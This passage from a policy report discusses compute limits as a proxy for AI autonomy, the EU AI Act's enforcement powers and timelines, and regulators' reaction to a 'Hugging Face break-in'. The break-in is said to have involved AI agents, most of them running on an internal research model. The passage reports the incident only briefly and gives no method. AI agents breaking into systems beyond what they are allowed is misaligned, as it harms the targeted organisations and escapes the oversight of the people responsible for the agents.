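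Training computation is also a poor measure of autonomy, because the same model can be a chatbot or an agent. And a model can often solve harder problems if it uses more computation while running. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, argues that rules should depend on the sequences of actions that agents carry out on their own. Aguirre suggests limiting computation both for training models, to 10²⁷ FLOP, and for running them, to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Limits on running models would also restrict how many copies of a model can work together at full speed, but they would not stop a small agent from doing something dangerous.

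By late 2026, the EU had begun to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Gao (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the Act's rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems will apply from December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products from August 2028.

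The Hugging Face break-in was an early test. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Most of the agents involved in the break-in ran on an internal research model, so a rule that applied only once a company put a model on the market would not have covered them.
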